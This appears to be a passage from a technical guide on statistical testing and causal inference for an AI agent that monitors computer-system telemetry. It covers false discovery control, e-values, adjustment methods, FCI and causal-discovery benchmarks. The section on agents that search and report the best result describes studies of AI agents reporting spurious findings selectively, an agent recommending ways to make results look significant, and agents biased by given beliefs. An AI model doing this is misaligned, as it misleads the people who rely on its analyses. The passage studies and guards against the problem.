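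The choice between Bonferroni and Benjamini–Hochberg matters most when the data is good. In the earlier example, with 500 real links and 80% power at the 5% threshold, Bonferroni would find about 3 of the real links and Benjamini–Hochberg about 9. With five times as much data, Bonferroni would find about 413, and Benjamini–Hochberg would find about 493 plus about 26 false ones.

### Tests that never end

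These procedures need all the p-values at once, but a monitoring agent keeps forming new hypotheses. It could divide its 5% among successive tests, allowing 2.5% for the first, 1.25% for the second and so on. By the tenth test, though, the threshold would be about 0.005%.

Online false discovery control is less wasteful because the agent gets back part of its error budget after each discovery. A longer list of findings can contain more false ones without pushing the false share above the limit. *Improving online FDR procedures via online analogs of e-closure and compound e-values* (2026) describes recent methods that update the list of discoveries at every step. Telemetry is hard because anomalies are rare and the budget can run down between discoveries. *Online false discovery rate control for anomaly detection in time series* (Rebjock, Kurt and colleagues, 2021) presents rules that keep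 their statistical power when anomalies are rare and successive test results depend on one another.

Retesting the same pair of streams as data comes in can also produce false links. If the agent runs an ordinary 5% test every minute and stops at the first significant result, it will eventually report a link between any two unrelated streams. E-values solve this problem. An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 if there is no link, like the winnings from a fair bet.

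For example, suppose the agent forecasts two streams from their own pasts, and each is equally likely to land above or below its forecast. If the streams are unrelated, they land on the same side half the time. The agent starts with a capital of 1 and each minute bets 20% of it that they will land on the same side, so the capital is multiplied by 1.2 if they do and by 0.8 if they don't. If the streams are unrelated, the expected capital stays at 1, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The agent can therefore check as often as it likes and report a link when the capital reaches 20. If the streams land on the same side 60% of the time, this typically takes about 150 minutes.

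The e-value version of Benjamini–Hochberg reports the k largest e-values, where k is again the largest number for which all k of them are at least m/(kq). It is valid under any dependence between the tests. If 500 of the 499,500 pairs had links as strong as the one in the example, each would need a capital of about 20,000, which takes about 490 minutes to reach, and an agent may not have that long in an outage.

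*Propose, Don't Judge* (Qu, Chen and Wang, 2026) measured this trade-off for agents that look for patterns in stock returns. The agent could propose any pattern, but a fixed program that it could not alter judged each one by betting only on returns from after the proposal. On ten years of Chinese data, three looser rules modelled on common practice let through 5 to 11 times as many unprofitable patterns as the fixed program did when a simple script made the proposals, and 2.6 to 4.9 times as many when a language model did. However, a good pattern waited about 500 trading days for the program's approval, and the resulting portfolio did worse than one built without this check. The guarantee also requires that the proposer know nothing about the later data, and a replay of past years cannot ensure this if the language model trained on them.

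### POPPER

Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, applied e-values to hypotheses in ordinary language. Their system, POPPER, takes a claim such as "gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2", a protein involved in immune responses. One agent proposes a measurable consequence of the claim, seeing only the names and descriptions of the available data tables. A separate check rejects proposals that have too little to do with the claim. A second agent then writes code to run the test and returns a p-value. POPPER converts each p-value p into an e-value and multiplies the results together. In the published example, the formula is

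e = 0.5/√p.

The first test of ZAP70 gave p = 1, so the total was 0.5. The second gave p = 0.0088 and raised it to 2.67. The third produced no p-value. The fourth gave p = 0.00047 and brought the reported total to 30.78, which matches the formula if the third test counts as p = 1. With an error limit of 10%, POPPER accepts a claim once the total reaches 10, so it accepted this one.

POPPER's guarantee holds only under three conditions. If the main claim is false, every consequence that POPPER tests must also be false. The agent must choose each test without seeing the data that test will use. The decision to stop may depend only on the evidence gathered so far.

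Huang and colleagues measured POPPER's error rate by shuffling the columns of the data, so that any link it reported would be false. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet and an error limit of 10%, POPPER accepted 10.3%, 8.2% and 8.5% of false claims in three sets of tests. The first figure is slightly over the limit but within the variation between runs. On unshuffled data, POPPER accepted between 58% and 64% of the claims that the researchers took to be true. Combining the p-values with Fisher's older method raised the error rates to between 17% and 31%. Without the relevance check, the error rates were 13%, 34% and 30%.

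The guarantee fails if the agent chooses irrelevant tests or computes p-values wrongly, which is why the error rate rose to 23% in one set and 78% in another with the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku. All these models are now old, so the rates are more useful for showing what can go wrong than for predicting what current models would do.

Shuffling columns also removes confounding, so the experiment shows only how well POPPER avoids chance links. The second test of ZAP70 looked for correlations between gene activity in different tissues, which a common cause could produce. POPPER also judges one claim at a time. An agent that proposes many claims needs to limit false findings across all of them, which is the aim of *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026).

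### Agents that search and report the best result

All of these corrections require a count of the tests, or at least a rule fixed before the data arrives. An agent that tries several analyses and reports only one may provide neither.

*Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (Liu, 2026) gave four agents simulated monthly returns and eight possible predictors, and asked each whether it had a model that would beat a simple average. In the 110 samples where no predictor worked, the agents reported success 16% to 44% of the time, compared with 8% for a conventional test with Holm's correction, a refinement of Bonferroni's. Nor was any agent clearly better than the test at detecting real predictors when the two were compared at equal false-positive rates.

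Liu then added one sentence telling three of the agents to report success only if the result would be significant at 5% after taking every analysis they had tried into account:

| Agent | False positives before | After | Real predictors detected before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% | 3% | 74% | 45% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% | 0% | 59% | 6% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 41% | 1% | 71% | 15% |

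Opus ended up at least as sensitive as a conventional test with a similar false-positive rate, which would detect about 39% of the real predictors. The two GPT models became far more cautious than the instruction required; a conventional test with a 1% false-positive rate would still detect about 25%. Naming a threshold therefore helps, but the agent must still decide how to apply it, and different models do so very differently.

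A randomised experiment does not protect against this kind of search. In *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) had eleven models analyse experiments in which the treatment had no effect. Each model could revise its analysis for ten rounds after seeing the results. The models' 95% intervals wrongly excluded zero in 11.1% of cases, against an expected 5%. The rate was 6.8%, about the same as the 7.5% for the models' first analyses, when the data arrived in batches and the model had to choose its analysis of each batch before seeing the outcomes. The model could still use what it learned from one batch to analyse later ones.

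Users can push agents towards selective reporting too. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that helps Meta staff analyse experiments on the company's products. In some sessions the agent recommended ways to make results look significant, such as removing days with unfavourable readings. Some users got it to search for any seven-day period with a significant effect. Analysts' time used to limit such searches, but an agent can run each additional comparison in seconds. Meta's team audits sessions for this behaviour and holds that launch decisions should rest on metrics, criteria and a duration fixed in advance. The team does not report how common the behaviour was.

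Giving an agent a belief can sway its results even when nobody asks for a particular result. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents a belief, such as that immigration weakens support for the welfare state, and told them to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent tried 100 analyses and reported one. Agents with opposite beliefs reached systematically different results from the same data, even after the researchers had used randomisation to break the connection between immigration and attitudes. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) told two agents to choose whichever defensible analysis best fitted the hypothesis. This barely changed their estimates, but it reversed the conclusion of one agent. The effect of such pressure evidently varies with the agent and the task.

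Reading the final report is a poor way to catch selective reporting. Of the 160 reports in the study by Miao and colleagues, 86% passed a methodological review by another AI system. Human reviewers checked a sample of 40, and for 78% of those, most reviewers found no major error. Each analysis was defensible alone, and the reviewers could not see the others. Selective reporting is easier to catch with a record of the search. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) tested whether a language model could tell when automated research systems had reported only their best results. The model caught 32% of cases from the paper alone and 67% with the logs and code, with about the same rate of false positives.

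Another check is to run the agent on data that contains no links. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) asked a coding agent yes-or-no questions about 11 datasets. They asked each question 100 times on the real data and 100 times on versions with shuffled columns. For six datasets, a "yes" was not well supported, although a single run might have given that answer. In one of the six, the agent leaned towards "yes" overall, but its answers overlapped too much with those it gave on shuffled data. The agent's stated confidence poorly predicted whether its answer would hold up across runs. For telemetry, shuffling individual readings would destroy the autocorrelation and make chance links look rarer than they are. Shifting a whole stream by a few days avoids this, as long as the stream has no lasting trend.

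### Links that survive every correction

In all these procedures, a finding counts as false when the streams are unrelated. A correlation that comes from a common cause counts as a true discovery, and more data makes it more significant.

In the autoscaler example, the misleading gap in error rates was about 12 standard errors, well beyond the roughly 5.3 that a Bonferroni correction requires for 499,500 pairs. With 200 periods on each side instead of 1,000, the gap would typically still reach 5.3 standard errors.

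Even weak confounding produces significant correlations given enough data. If a hidden common cause gives two streams a correlation of 0.1, the test statistic is about 0.1 × √n for n independent readings, and it passes the 5.3 threshold at around 2,800 readings. One-minute readings with an autocorrelation of 0.95 provide as much information as 2,800 independent ones in about five and a half weeks. Many streams in a computer system respond to the same traffic and daily schedule, so an agent with months of data may find that a large share of all pairs are significantly correlated.

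Other systematic errors survive in the same way. *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026) tested trading strategies that language models had found, accounting for how many each model had tried. None passed, but a strategy that the researchers had given access to future prices passed easily, because its success was not due to luck. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) warns that agents can quickly try new ways of preparing and testing data, but without access to experiments they mostly rearrange the hypotheses that the existing data seems to support. Keeping the false discovery rate at 5% means that at most 5% of reported links are expected to be due to chance, but all the others could still be confounded.

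## What observation alone can establish when common causes are hidden

Suppose two services, X and Y, are each slow half the time. In one possible system, X affects Y, and in each period Y matches X's state with probability 0.9. In another, X has no effect on Y, but both depend on a shared disk, U, that no data stream records. X is slow exactly when U is slow, and Y matches U's state with probability 0.9.

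A system in which service X drives service Y can produce the same data as one in which a shared disk drives both. In each system, both services are slow in 45% of periods, both are fast in 45%, only X is slow in 5%, and only Y is slow in 5%. An agent could watch for years without learning which system it has. It can tell them apart only by acting on X. If X drives Y, then Y is slow 90% of the time when the agent keeps X slow and 10% of the time when it keeps X fast. If the disk drives both, Y is slow half the time whatever the agent does to X.

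### The argument against a passive agent

Bareinboim and colleagues (2022) proved in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* that this problem is general. Their causal hierarchy theorem states that, for almost every structural causal model, the facts on one of Pearl's three levels do not determine the facts on the level above. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception.

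When common causes may be hidden, observation alone never determines the effects of every possible intervention. If any variables in a model are correlated, one can build a second model with the same observed probabilities in which a single hidden variable sets all the variables and none of them affects another. If no variables are correlated, one can add an effect without changing the observed probabilities. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) describes a family of systems with n variables in which even unlimited observation leaves out information about interventions, and the missing amount grows in proportion to n².

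An argument against relying on a passive agent follows:

1. The agent has only records of what the system did when left alone.
2. If X drives Y, some model with a hidden common cause would have produced the same records.
3. The two models disagree about what happens when the agent sets X.
4. The records therefore cannot tell the agent what setting X will do.

The reasoning is sound, but agents rarely have only records to work with. Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading the theorem as a general impossibility result, because modest assumptions about the system can allow causal conclusions. An agent working in a computer system can often get such assumptions from the system's builders. Its records may also include the common cause, or changes that someone made from outside the system.

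### Recorded common causes

An effect is identifiable if every model with the assumed causal graph and the observed probabilities gives the same value for it. The effect of X on Y becomes identifiable if a stream records the disk and nothing else connects the two services.

The general rule is the back-door criterion. A back-door path between X and Y is a path that starts with an arrow into X, such as X ← U → Y. Holding a variable constant blocks a path through it, unless the variable is a collider on that path. A collider blocks the path by itself, and holding it or one of its effects constant opens the path. If a set of variables Z blocks every back-door path and includes no effects of X, then

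P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z).

This calculation recovered the true effect of the autoscaler. The variables adjusted for must not be effects of X. Extra servers reduce errors partly by shortening queues, so an agent that compared only periods with equal queues would remove some of the benefit it was trying to measure. Leban and colleagues test this skill by asking agents which variables they must *not* adjust for.

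Adjustment also requires that each value of X occur at each level of the confounder. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) gives the example of a clinic that gives one treatment to the oldest fifth of its patients and another to everyone else. With one set of numbers the example allows, 37.5% of the younger patients recover and none of the older ones do. Yet the treatment given to the older patients would cure 40% of all patients if everyone received it, compared with 30% for the other treatment.

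Recording age would not solve the clinic's problem, because older patients received only the better treatment and younger patients received only the other one. An agent faces the same problem with an autoscaler that always adds servers above a certain load and never below it. The autoscaler in the earlier example was easier to study because its mistakes broke this pattern.

### Knowledge of how the system works

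Engineers know much more about a computer system than biologists know about a cell, because people built the computer system. Configuration files and traces show which services call one another and which machines they share. Leaving an arrow out of a causal graph is a stronger assumption than including one, and this information can justify some of those omissions. It can also mislead, since a list of calls does not include every shared resource.

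Knowing how X affects Y can even make up for a hidden confounder. Suppose engineers turn on detailed logging when they suspect trouble. The trouble also causes errors, but no stream records it. Detailed logging affects errors only by keeping a disk busy, and the trouble affects the disk only through the logging. The graph has the arrows trouble → logging → disk → errors and trouble → errors.

Errors occur in 49.5% of periods with detailed logging and 20.5% of periods without it, a gap of 29 points. To find out how much of this comes from the logging, the agent measures the two steps separately:

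| | Disk busy | Error rate when disk is busy | Error rate when disk is not busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed logging | 75% of periods | 52% | 42% |
| Normal logging | 25% of periods | 28% | 18% |

Logging makes a busy disk 50 points more likely. A busy disk raises the error rate by 10 points, whichever kind of logging is on. The effect of logging on errors is therefore 0.5 × 10, or 5 points, and trouble accounts for the other 24. This is front-door adjustment. If M is the variable in the middle, the general formula is

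P(y | do(x)) = Σ_m P(m | x) Σ_x′ P(y | m, x′) P(x′).

The agent does not have to recognise such patterns itself. Leban and colleagues explain that a known algorithm can determine, for any given graph, whether an effect is identifiable. The harness could run it before the agent estimates anything. But the result is reliable only if the graph is correct. If trouble also made the disk busy directly, the 5-point estimate would be wrong, and nobody could tell from the table.

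Logs can help build the graph because some lines describe a mechanism. When an autoscaler records that it added two servers because load passed 80%, the agent learns that load drives the number of servers, which no correlation could establish. When an operating system records that it killed a process because memory had run out, the agent learns why that process stopped. Such lines do not contradict the theorem, because they contain causal knowledge from outside the data, supplied by a programmer who knew how the program works.

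A log line usually records only the immediate cause, and only if the programmer anticipated it. A timeout message shows which service failed to answer but not what delayed it. The autoscaler's message doesn't show how the new servers affected errors.

### Changes made for unrelated reasons

An agent that has changed nothing may still have records of interventions by others. Engineers restart services, release code and alter settings, and some of these changes work as natural experiments. How useful a change is as evidence depends on why someone made it. If an engineer restarted a service because errors were rising, the errors are a reason for the restart as well as a possible result of it. A release that reaches servers in random order is much better evidence. A restart scheduled for 3 a.m. falls in between, since the time of day may also affect errors.

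Even a strict rule can provide a comparison. If an autoscaler adds servers when load passes 80%, periods at 79% and 81% have nearly the same load but different numbers of servers. Comparing them shows the effect of extra servers near 80% load, but not at 30%.

An outside variable Z may influence X without fully determining it. Z is an instrument if it also shares no causes with Y and affects Y only through X. In the irrigation scenario from Leban and colleagues, the instrument is a subsidy that encourages farmers to irrigate. The subsidy does not depend on the soil's unrecorded permeability, and it affects erosion only through irrigation.

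For an instrument with two values, the agent divides its effect on Y by its effect on X:

(E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0]) / (E[X | Z = 1] − E[X | Z = 0]).

Suppose no data stream measures load in the autoscaler example, but on randomly chosen days a cloud provider's quota prevents the autoscaler from adding servers. Errors occur in 30% of periods on those days and 25.25% on the others, so the quota raises the share of periods with errors by 4.75 percentage points. It also lowers the share of periods with extra servers from 50% to zero. The estimated effect of extra servers is therefore −4.75 / 0.5 = −9.5 percentage points.

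Extra servers lower errors by only 7.5 points on average across all periods. The instrument gives a larger figure because the quota matters only when the autoscaler would have added servers, which is mostly under high load, when they help most. An agent deciding whether to disable the autoscaler needs the larger figure, while one deciding whether to run extra servers all the time needs the 7.5-point average.

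An agent can help itself detect confounding by checking a negative control, which is an outcome that X cannot affect but the suspected hidden cause can. Suppose a payment service runs on its own machines, which the autoscaler never touches, and its error rate is 40% under high load and 10% under low load. Even if no stream records load, the agent will find payment errors in 37% of periods with extra servers and 13% of periods without. The extra servers cannot have caused that gap, so the agent should suspect that the similar gap in the original service also has another cause.

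Finding no gap would be weaker evidence, because the payment service may not share the hidden cause. Some methods use negative controls to correct for confounding as well as to detect it, but they need further assumptions. *Conditioning-Depth Diagnostics for Hidden Memory in Temporal Causal Discovery* (Adedayo, 2026) lists these assumptions alongside those of other approaches.

### What several streams can reveal

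Observing two correlated data streams is not enough to rule out a hidden common cause, but observing four sometimes is. The method relies on conditional independence, where X and Y are conditionally independent given Z if knowing X gives no further information about Y once Z is known.

Under the Markov assumption, if a causal graph includes all common causes, each variable is independent of everything it does not affect, given its direct causes. To infer a graph from data, an algorithm also needs faithfulness, the assumption that the data contain no independences except those the graph implies. Without it, two variables could be uncorrelated because two causal paths between them cancel out.

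Robins, Scheines and colleagues (2003), in *Uniform consistency in causal inference*, give an example with variables scaled to have variance 1. A hidden Z affects X with strength 0.9 and Y with strength −0.8, while X affects Y with strength 0.72. The covariance of X and Y is

0.72 + 0.9 × (−0.8) = 0,

so X looks irrelevant to Y despite having a large effect.

Faithfulness is harder to defend as an assumption for computer systems. The usual defence is that exact cancellation has probability zero when causal strengths are drawn at random from a smooth distribution. But engineers design controllers to cancel effects out, and the assumption fits worse the better a controller works. For example, an autoscaler that always added just enough servers to keep the error rate constant would leave load and errors uncorrelated, although load causes errors.

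FCI, short for Fast Causal Inference, is the standard algorithm for inferring a causal graph when there may be hidden common causes. Suppose an agent has four streams: backup activity, customer uploads, a disk's response time and a database's query time. Backups and uploads are independent of each other. Both are correlated with query time, but neither carries any further information about it once the disk's response time is known. FCI proceeds as follows:

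1. It joins every pair of streams with an edge that has a circle at each end, written o–o. A circle means "unknown".
2. It tests each pair for independence, first alone and then given other streams. If a pair passes any such test, FCI deletes the edge and notes which streams made the pair independent. Here it deletes backups–uploads, backups–query time and uploads–query time.
3. It looks for three streams in a row whose ends are not joined. If the middle stream was not needed to make the ends independent, it must be a collider, and FCI draws arrowheads into it. This gives backups o→ disk ←o uploads.
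4. Hidden causes can make it necessary to condition on streams that are not direct neighbours. FCI works out which ones could matter, tests the remaining pairs again and deletes any further edges. It then redoes the arrowheads. Nothing changes in this example.
5. It applies ten rules until none of them adds anything. One of these rules settles the last edge. An arrowhead from query time into the disk would make the disk a collider between backups and query time, but then the two could not be independent given the disk. The edge must be disk → query time.

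*Federated Causal Discovery Across Heterogeneous Datasets under Latent Confounding* (2026) recounts that the original algorithm had only some of these rules. With all ten, and if every independence test gives the right answer, FCI extracts everything that the pattern of independences can reveal. The result is a partial ancestral graph, whose edges have these meanings if the data are free of selection effects:

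| Edge | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A → B | A causes B, directly or through other variables. A hidden common cause may also contribute. |
| A ↔ B | Neither causes the other. They have a hidden common cause. |
| A o→ B | B does not cause A. A may cause B, they may have a hidden common cause, or both. |
| A o–o B | The independences do not determine whether either causes the other. |

For the two services at the start, FCI would return only X o–o Y. FCI gives more cautious results than the older PC algorithm, which assumes there are no hidden common causes. Colombo, Maathuis and colleagues (2011), in *Learning high-dimensional directed acyclic graphs with latent and selection variables*, consider three variables, A, B and C, where one hidden cause drives A and B and another drives B and C. PC returns A → B ← C, which wrongly makes A and C causes of B. FCI returns A o→ B ←o C, which leaves open whether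 A and C cause B or only share hidden causes with it.

An uncertain graph can still help an agent choose an action. Park and Lee developed a method for finding the sets of variables that might be best to intervene on in at least one of the graphs the uncertain edges allow. The agent can ignore all other sets.

### A pattern that excludes a hidden common cause

The arrow from the disk to query time supports a stronger conclusion than most arrows in FCI's output, because the pattern around it also rules out a hidden common cause of the two. If a hidden variable U affected both, the graph would contain backups → disk ← U → query time, in which the disk is a collider. Among periods with an equally slow disk, those with few backups would then tend to have high U. Backups would therefore help predict U, and so query time, even after the agent controlled for the disk. The agent found that they don't,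 so there is no such U.

A linear example shows how large the trace would be. Suppose backups, uploads, U and random noise each have variance 1, and the disk's response time is their sum. Suppose also that query time is the disk's response time plus U plus more noise of variance 1. When the disk's response time is held constant, backups and query time have a correlation of −0.22. Detecting it four times out of five would take about 160 independent readings, or more if U had a weaker effect.

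*A theoretical study of Y structures for causal discovery* (Mani, Spirtes and Cooper, 2012) examines this pattern, which is named for its shape. Backups and uploads must be independent of each other and become irrelevant to query time once the disk's slowness is known. They don't have to cause that slowness and may just share hidden causes with it. *Local Constraint-Based Causal Discovery under Selection Bias* (2022) proves that an extended version of the pattern remains valid with feedback loops and selected data, both of which are common in telemetry.

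If the agent knows the order of events, it may need only three streams. Robins and colleagues describe a case in which A precedes B and B precedes C. If all three pairs are correlated, and A and C are independent given B alone, then faithfulness implies that B causes C. This test requires accurate timestamps and accurate measurements of B. If the disk's response time (B) is measured with error, backups (A) will still help predict query time (C) after the agent accounts for the measured response time, so the required independence will not appear.

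When no such pattern exists, the agent can look for signs that something is missing. Adedayo's method repeatedly infers a graph from time series, using more of the past each time. If the recorded streams capture the state of the system, the inferred links should stop changing. In ten simulated systems with a hidden common driver, the links kept changing in all ten with one algorithm and in eight with another. They stayed stable in the systems without a hidden driver. Omitted delays and measurement problems can also keep the links changing, so the method shows that the records are incomplete but not why.

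Stronger assumptions about the form of the relationships between variables can make it possible to identify more causal links. *Provable Guarantees and Efficient Learning of Structural Equation Models with Latent Confounders* (2026), for example, presents a linear model in which an algorithm can recover the causal links between recorded variables despite hidden common causes.

### How strong would the hidden cause have to be?

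When an effect is not identifiable, the data still limit how large it can be. Suppose again that no stream records load in the autoscaler example. Half of all periods have extra servers, and errors occur in 36.5% of those. If every period had extra servers, the error rate would be at least 18.25% (0.5 × 0.365), if the other half had no errors, and at most 68.25%, if all of them had errors. By the same reasoning, the error rate would be between 7% and 57% if no period had extra servers.

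Extra servers could therefore lower the error rate by as much as 38.75 points or raise it by as much as 61.25. For yes-or-no variables, this kind of range is always 100 points wide and includes zero, so observation cannot show whether an action helps or harms without further assumptions.

Sensitivity analysis narrows the range by asking how strong a hidden cause would need to be. A common measure is the E-value, which Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding proposed in 2017. It is based on the risk ratio, RR, which here is 36.5% / 14% = 2.61. Suppose a hidden cause is up to a times as common in periods with extra servers as in periods without them, and multiplies the risk of errors by up to b. Confounding can then inflate the risk ratio by a factor of at most

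ab / (a + b − 1).

Setting a and b equal to each other, and this factor equal to RR, gives the E-value:

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)) = 2.61 + √(2.61 × 1.61) ≈ 4.65.

A hidden cause could explain the whole association if both of its ratios were about 4.7. If one were lower, the other would have to be higher.

Load exceeds this threshold in its associations with both extra servers and errors. High load is nine times as common in periods with extra servers as in periods without them (90% against 10%). It multiplies the risk of errors by five when there are no extra servers and by eight when there are. By the formula, confounding could inflate the risk ratio by a factor of up to 72 / 16 = 4.5, so the true ratio could be as low as 2.61 / 4.5 = 0.58, though it is 0.75 here.

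In medicine, an E-value of 4.7 would often be reassuring, because few unrecorded factors are so strongly related to both a treatment and a disease. It should reassure an agent much less, because automatic controls can tie an action almost perfectly to its trigger, which makes the risk ratio between them very large. If an autoscaler added servers only under high load, that ratio would be infinite, and high load would need to multiply the risk of errors by only 2.61 to explain the association between adding servers and errors. A high E-value also does not rule out selection bias or faulty measurement.

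### The limits of finite data

FCI's guarantees assume that every independence test gives the right answer, which no test can ensure. *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018) proves a limit on tests of whether X and Y are independent given a continuous variable Z. If a test wrongly reports a dependence at most 5% of the time, whatever the distribution of the data, then it also detects any real dependence at most 5% of the time. This is no better than ignoring the data and reporting a dependence at random 5% of the time.

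No two periods have exactly the same value of a continuous variable Z, so the test must assume that periods with similar values are comparable. If tiny differences in Z have large effects on both X and Y, the result can look like a direct link between X and Y, however large the sample.

The problem disappears if Z has only a few values, because the test can examine each one separately. But an agent cannot avoid the problem by sorting load into "high" and "low". Suppose load follows a normal distribution, and two streams each equal load plus independent noise of the same variance. Their correlation is 0.5 overall but zero at any fixed load. Within either half, it is still 0.27 because load varies there too.

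Shah and Peters propose predicting X from Z and Y from Z, then testing whether the prediction errors are correlated. This works if the predictions are accurate enough, which depends on how smoothly X and Y vary with Z. An engineer may have good reason to believe that errors rise smoothly with load, but that belief comes from knowing the system.

Hidden common causes create a further problem, even when independence tests work well. Robins and colleagues call a method pointwise consistent if, for any given system, it almost never errs once it has enough data, and uniformly consistent if one amount of data is enough for every system. An agent can determine when it has enough data only if its method is uniformly consistent. Under the Markov and faithfulness assumptions, there are pointwise consistent tests for some causal effects when common causes may be hidden, but they proved that no useful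 test is uniformly consistent. Recording additional streams does not change this.

The reason is that faithfulness permits near-cancellation. If the strength of −0.8 in the example becomes −0.79, the correlation between X and Y is 0.009 instead of zero. An agent would need about 97,000 independent readings to have an 80% chance of detecting it. With far fewer, it would probably conclude that X does not affect Y, although the effect is as large as before. At −0.799, it would need about 9.7 million readings. However much data the agent has, some possible system is close enough to cancellation to mislead it.

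One response is to assume that near-cancellation does not happen either. *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference* (Zhang and Spirtes, 2012) requires every correlation that the graph allows, with or without other variables held constant, to exceed some fixed size. This restores the uniform guarantee but rules out weak causal links. *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of Causal Effects under the k-Triangle-Faithfulness Assumption* (Spirtes and Zhang, 2014) needs only a weaker assumption. With hundreds of streams, however, an enormous number of correlations must all be large enough.

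Robins and colleagues also consider an agent that starts with probabilities instead of fixed assumptions. If it thinks there is a reasonable chance that nothing hidden affects both streams, finding no correlation in a large sample will convince it that X does not affect Y. If it thinks the absence of hidden causes is very unlikely relative to the size of the sample, it will stay undecided. The second starting belief is usually more reasonable in telemetry, because so many streams respond to the same traffic.

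An agent that already knows the confounders from the design of the system can avoid much of this difficulty. *Probably approximately correct high-dimensional causal effect estimation given a valid adjustment set* (2024) points out that estimating an effect does not require faithfulness when the confounders are known, because there is no graph to discover. Robins and colleagues show that uniform guarantees exist in this case if the confounders take only a few values. Uniform guarantees also exist if someone sets X at random, which breaks its connection to every hidden cause.

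## How causal discovery algorithms perform on realistic data

An agent without a causal graph of a system can infer one by running a causal discovery algorithm on the system's telemetry. Time order helps because a cause cannot come after its effect. If the timestamps are right, only links between readings from the same interval are uncertain in direction. The algorithms also rely on assumptions that telemetry often violates, and recent tests have measured how much these violations matter.

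### How the algorithms work

To run Granger's test of whether X drives Y, an algorithm fits the regression

Yₜ = a₁Yₜ₋₁ + a₂Yₜ₋₂ + … + b₁Xₜ₋₁ + b₂Xₜ₋₂ + … + noise,

with further terms for the past of every other recorded stream. It reports a link if the b terms improve the prediction. With 1,000 streams and ten time lags, each regression has 10,000 such terms, which is often more than the data can support.

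PCMCI shortens the list first. Butler, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *One Thing Leads to Another*, describe its two stages:

1. For each stream, PCMCI starts with all earlier readings as candidate causes. It tests the most strongly correlated ones first, and drops any that carry no further information about the stream once other candidates are held constant.
2. It retests each remaining link from an earlier reading of X to the current reading of Y. This time it holds constant Y's other candidate causes and also the candidate causes of X, which stops autocorrelation from producing false links.

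In the earlier example, a database's load slowed checkout after one minute and search after two. If a stream records the load, PCMCI drops checkout as a candidate cause of search. Otherwise, PCMCI reports that checkout drives search, because it assumes there are no hidden common causes.

LPCMCI does not make this assumption. Like FCI, it returns a partial ancestral graph. In this case the graph contains the edge checkout o→ search, which leaves open whether checkout affects search. Data from another stream can resolve this. Suppose delays at a card processor slow checkout but are unrelated to search. If checkout affected search, those delays would affect search too. Because they don't, LPCMCI can conclude checkout ↔ search. Butler and colleagues point out that this edge does not identify the hidden cause. LPCMCI also needs much more computation, which typically limits it to modest numbers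 of streams.

Score-based methods look for the graph that fits the data best. DYNOTEARS models each stream as a weighted sum of past readings and of the other streams' current readings. It chooses the weights that minimise the squared prediction error plus a penalty on large weights. Links within one interval must not form a loop, and checking every possible graph would take too long. DYNOTEARS instead requires

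h(W) = tr(e^(W∘W)) − d = 0,

where d is the number of streams, W is the matrix of same-interval weights and W∘W squares each entry. Expanding the exponential gives a sum over all loops in the graph, so h is zero exactly when there are none. Because h changes smoothly with the weights, ordinary optimisation software can handle it.

Pretrained networks learn from many example systems with known causal graphs, then output a graph for new data in one pass. *Large Causal Models for Temporal Causal Discovery* (Kougioulis, Gkorgkolis and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained on 230,000 synthetic examples and 45,000 from simulators fitted to real data. It handles up to 12 streams and assumes there are no hidden common causes. The graph a pretrained network infers depends on how closely the new system resembles the ones it trained on.

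### Recovering known links

Two test suites cover most of these methods. One, *TCD-Arena* (Stein, Penzel and colleagues, 2026), uses simulated data with five or seven streams. It violates 33 assumptions one at a time, each at five levels of severity, and tests ten methods over about 30 million runs in total. The violations include hidden common causes, noisy sensors, missing readings and links that change over time. The score is the number of links one would have to add or delete to correct the inferred graph, divided by the number of true links, so a perfect graph scores 0 and an empty one scores 1.

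The other suite, *CausalRivers* (Stein, Shadaydeh and colleagues, 2025), contains five years of river flow measurements, taken every 15 minutes at 666 stations in eastern Germany and 494 in Bavaria. The true graph is clear because water flows downstream. Rain is a common cause that no station records. Methods are scored by AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen real link above a randomly chosen pair without one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

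| Method | Errors per true link, simulations (lower is better) | AUROC, groups of five river stations (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-correlation | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Granger regression | 0.42 | 0.80 |
| VARLiNGAM | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| PCMCI | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| DYNOTEARS | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Pretrained network | 0.53 | 0.65 |

The baseline, cross-correlation, only measures how strongly one stream correlates with earlier readings of another. VARLiNGAM is a linear method that uses the shape of the noise to determine the direction of links within the same time interval. The old Granger regression did well in both tests, while PCMCI did slightly worse than the baseline. The simulations somewhat favour regression because most of them are linear, but the rivers are not. PCMCI probably did poorly on the rivers partly because it assumes a fixed delay, whereas water travels faster when a river is high.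 On a subset of 42 stations, its score rose from 0.60 to 0.69 when it used only data from a month with almost no rain.

These scores are optimistic, because the researchers used the true graphs to choose each method's settings. In the simulations, NTS-NOTEARS, a nonlinear relative of DYNOTEARS, made 0.45 errors per true link with its best settings and 0.63 on average across settings. The time window mattered even more. Granger regression's errors rose from 0.42 to 0.78 when its window covered only one or two steps but causes acted over three or four. A window that was too long raised them only to 0.47, so an agent that does not know the delays should choose a long window.

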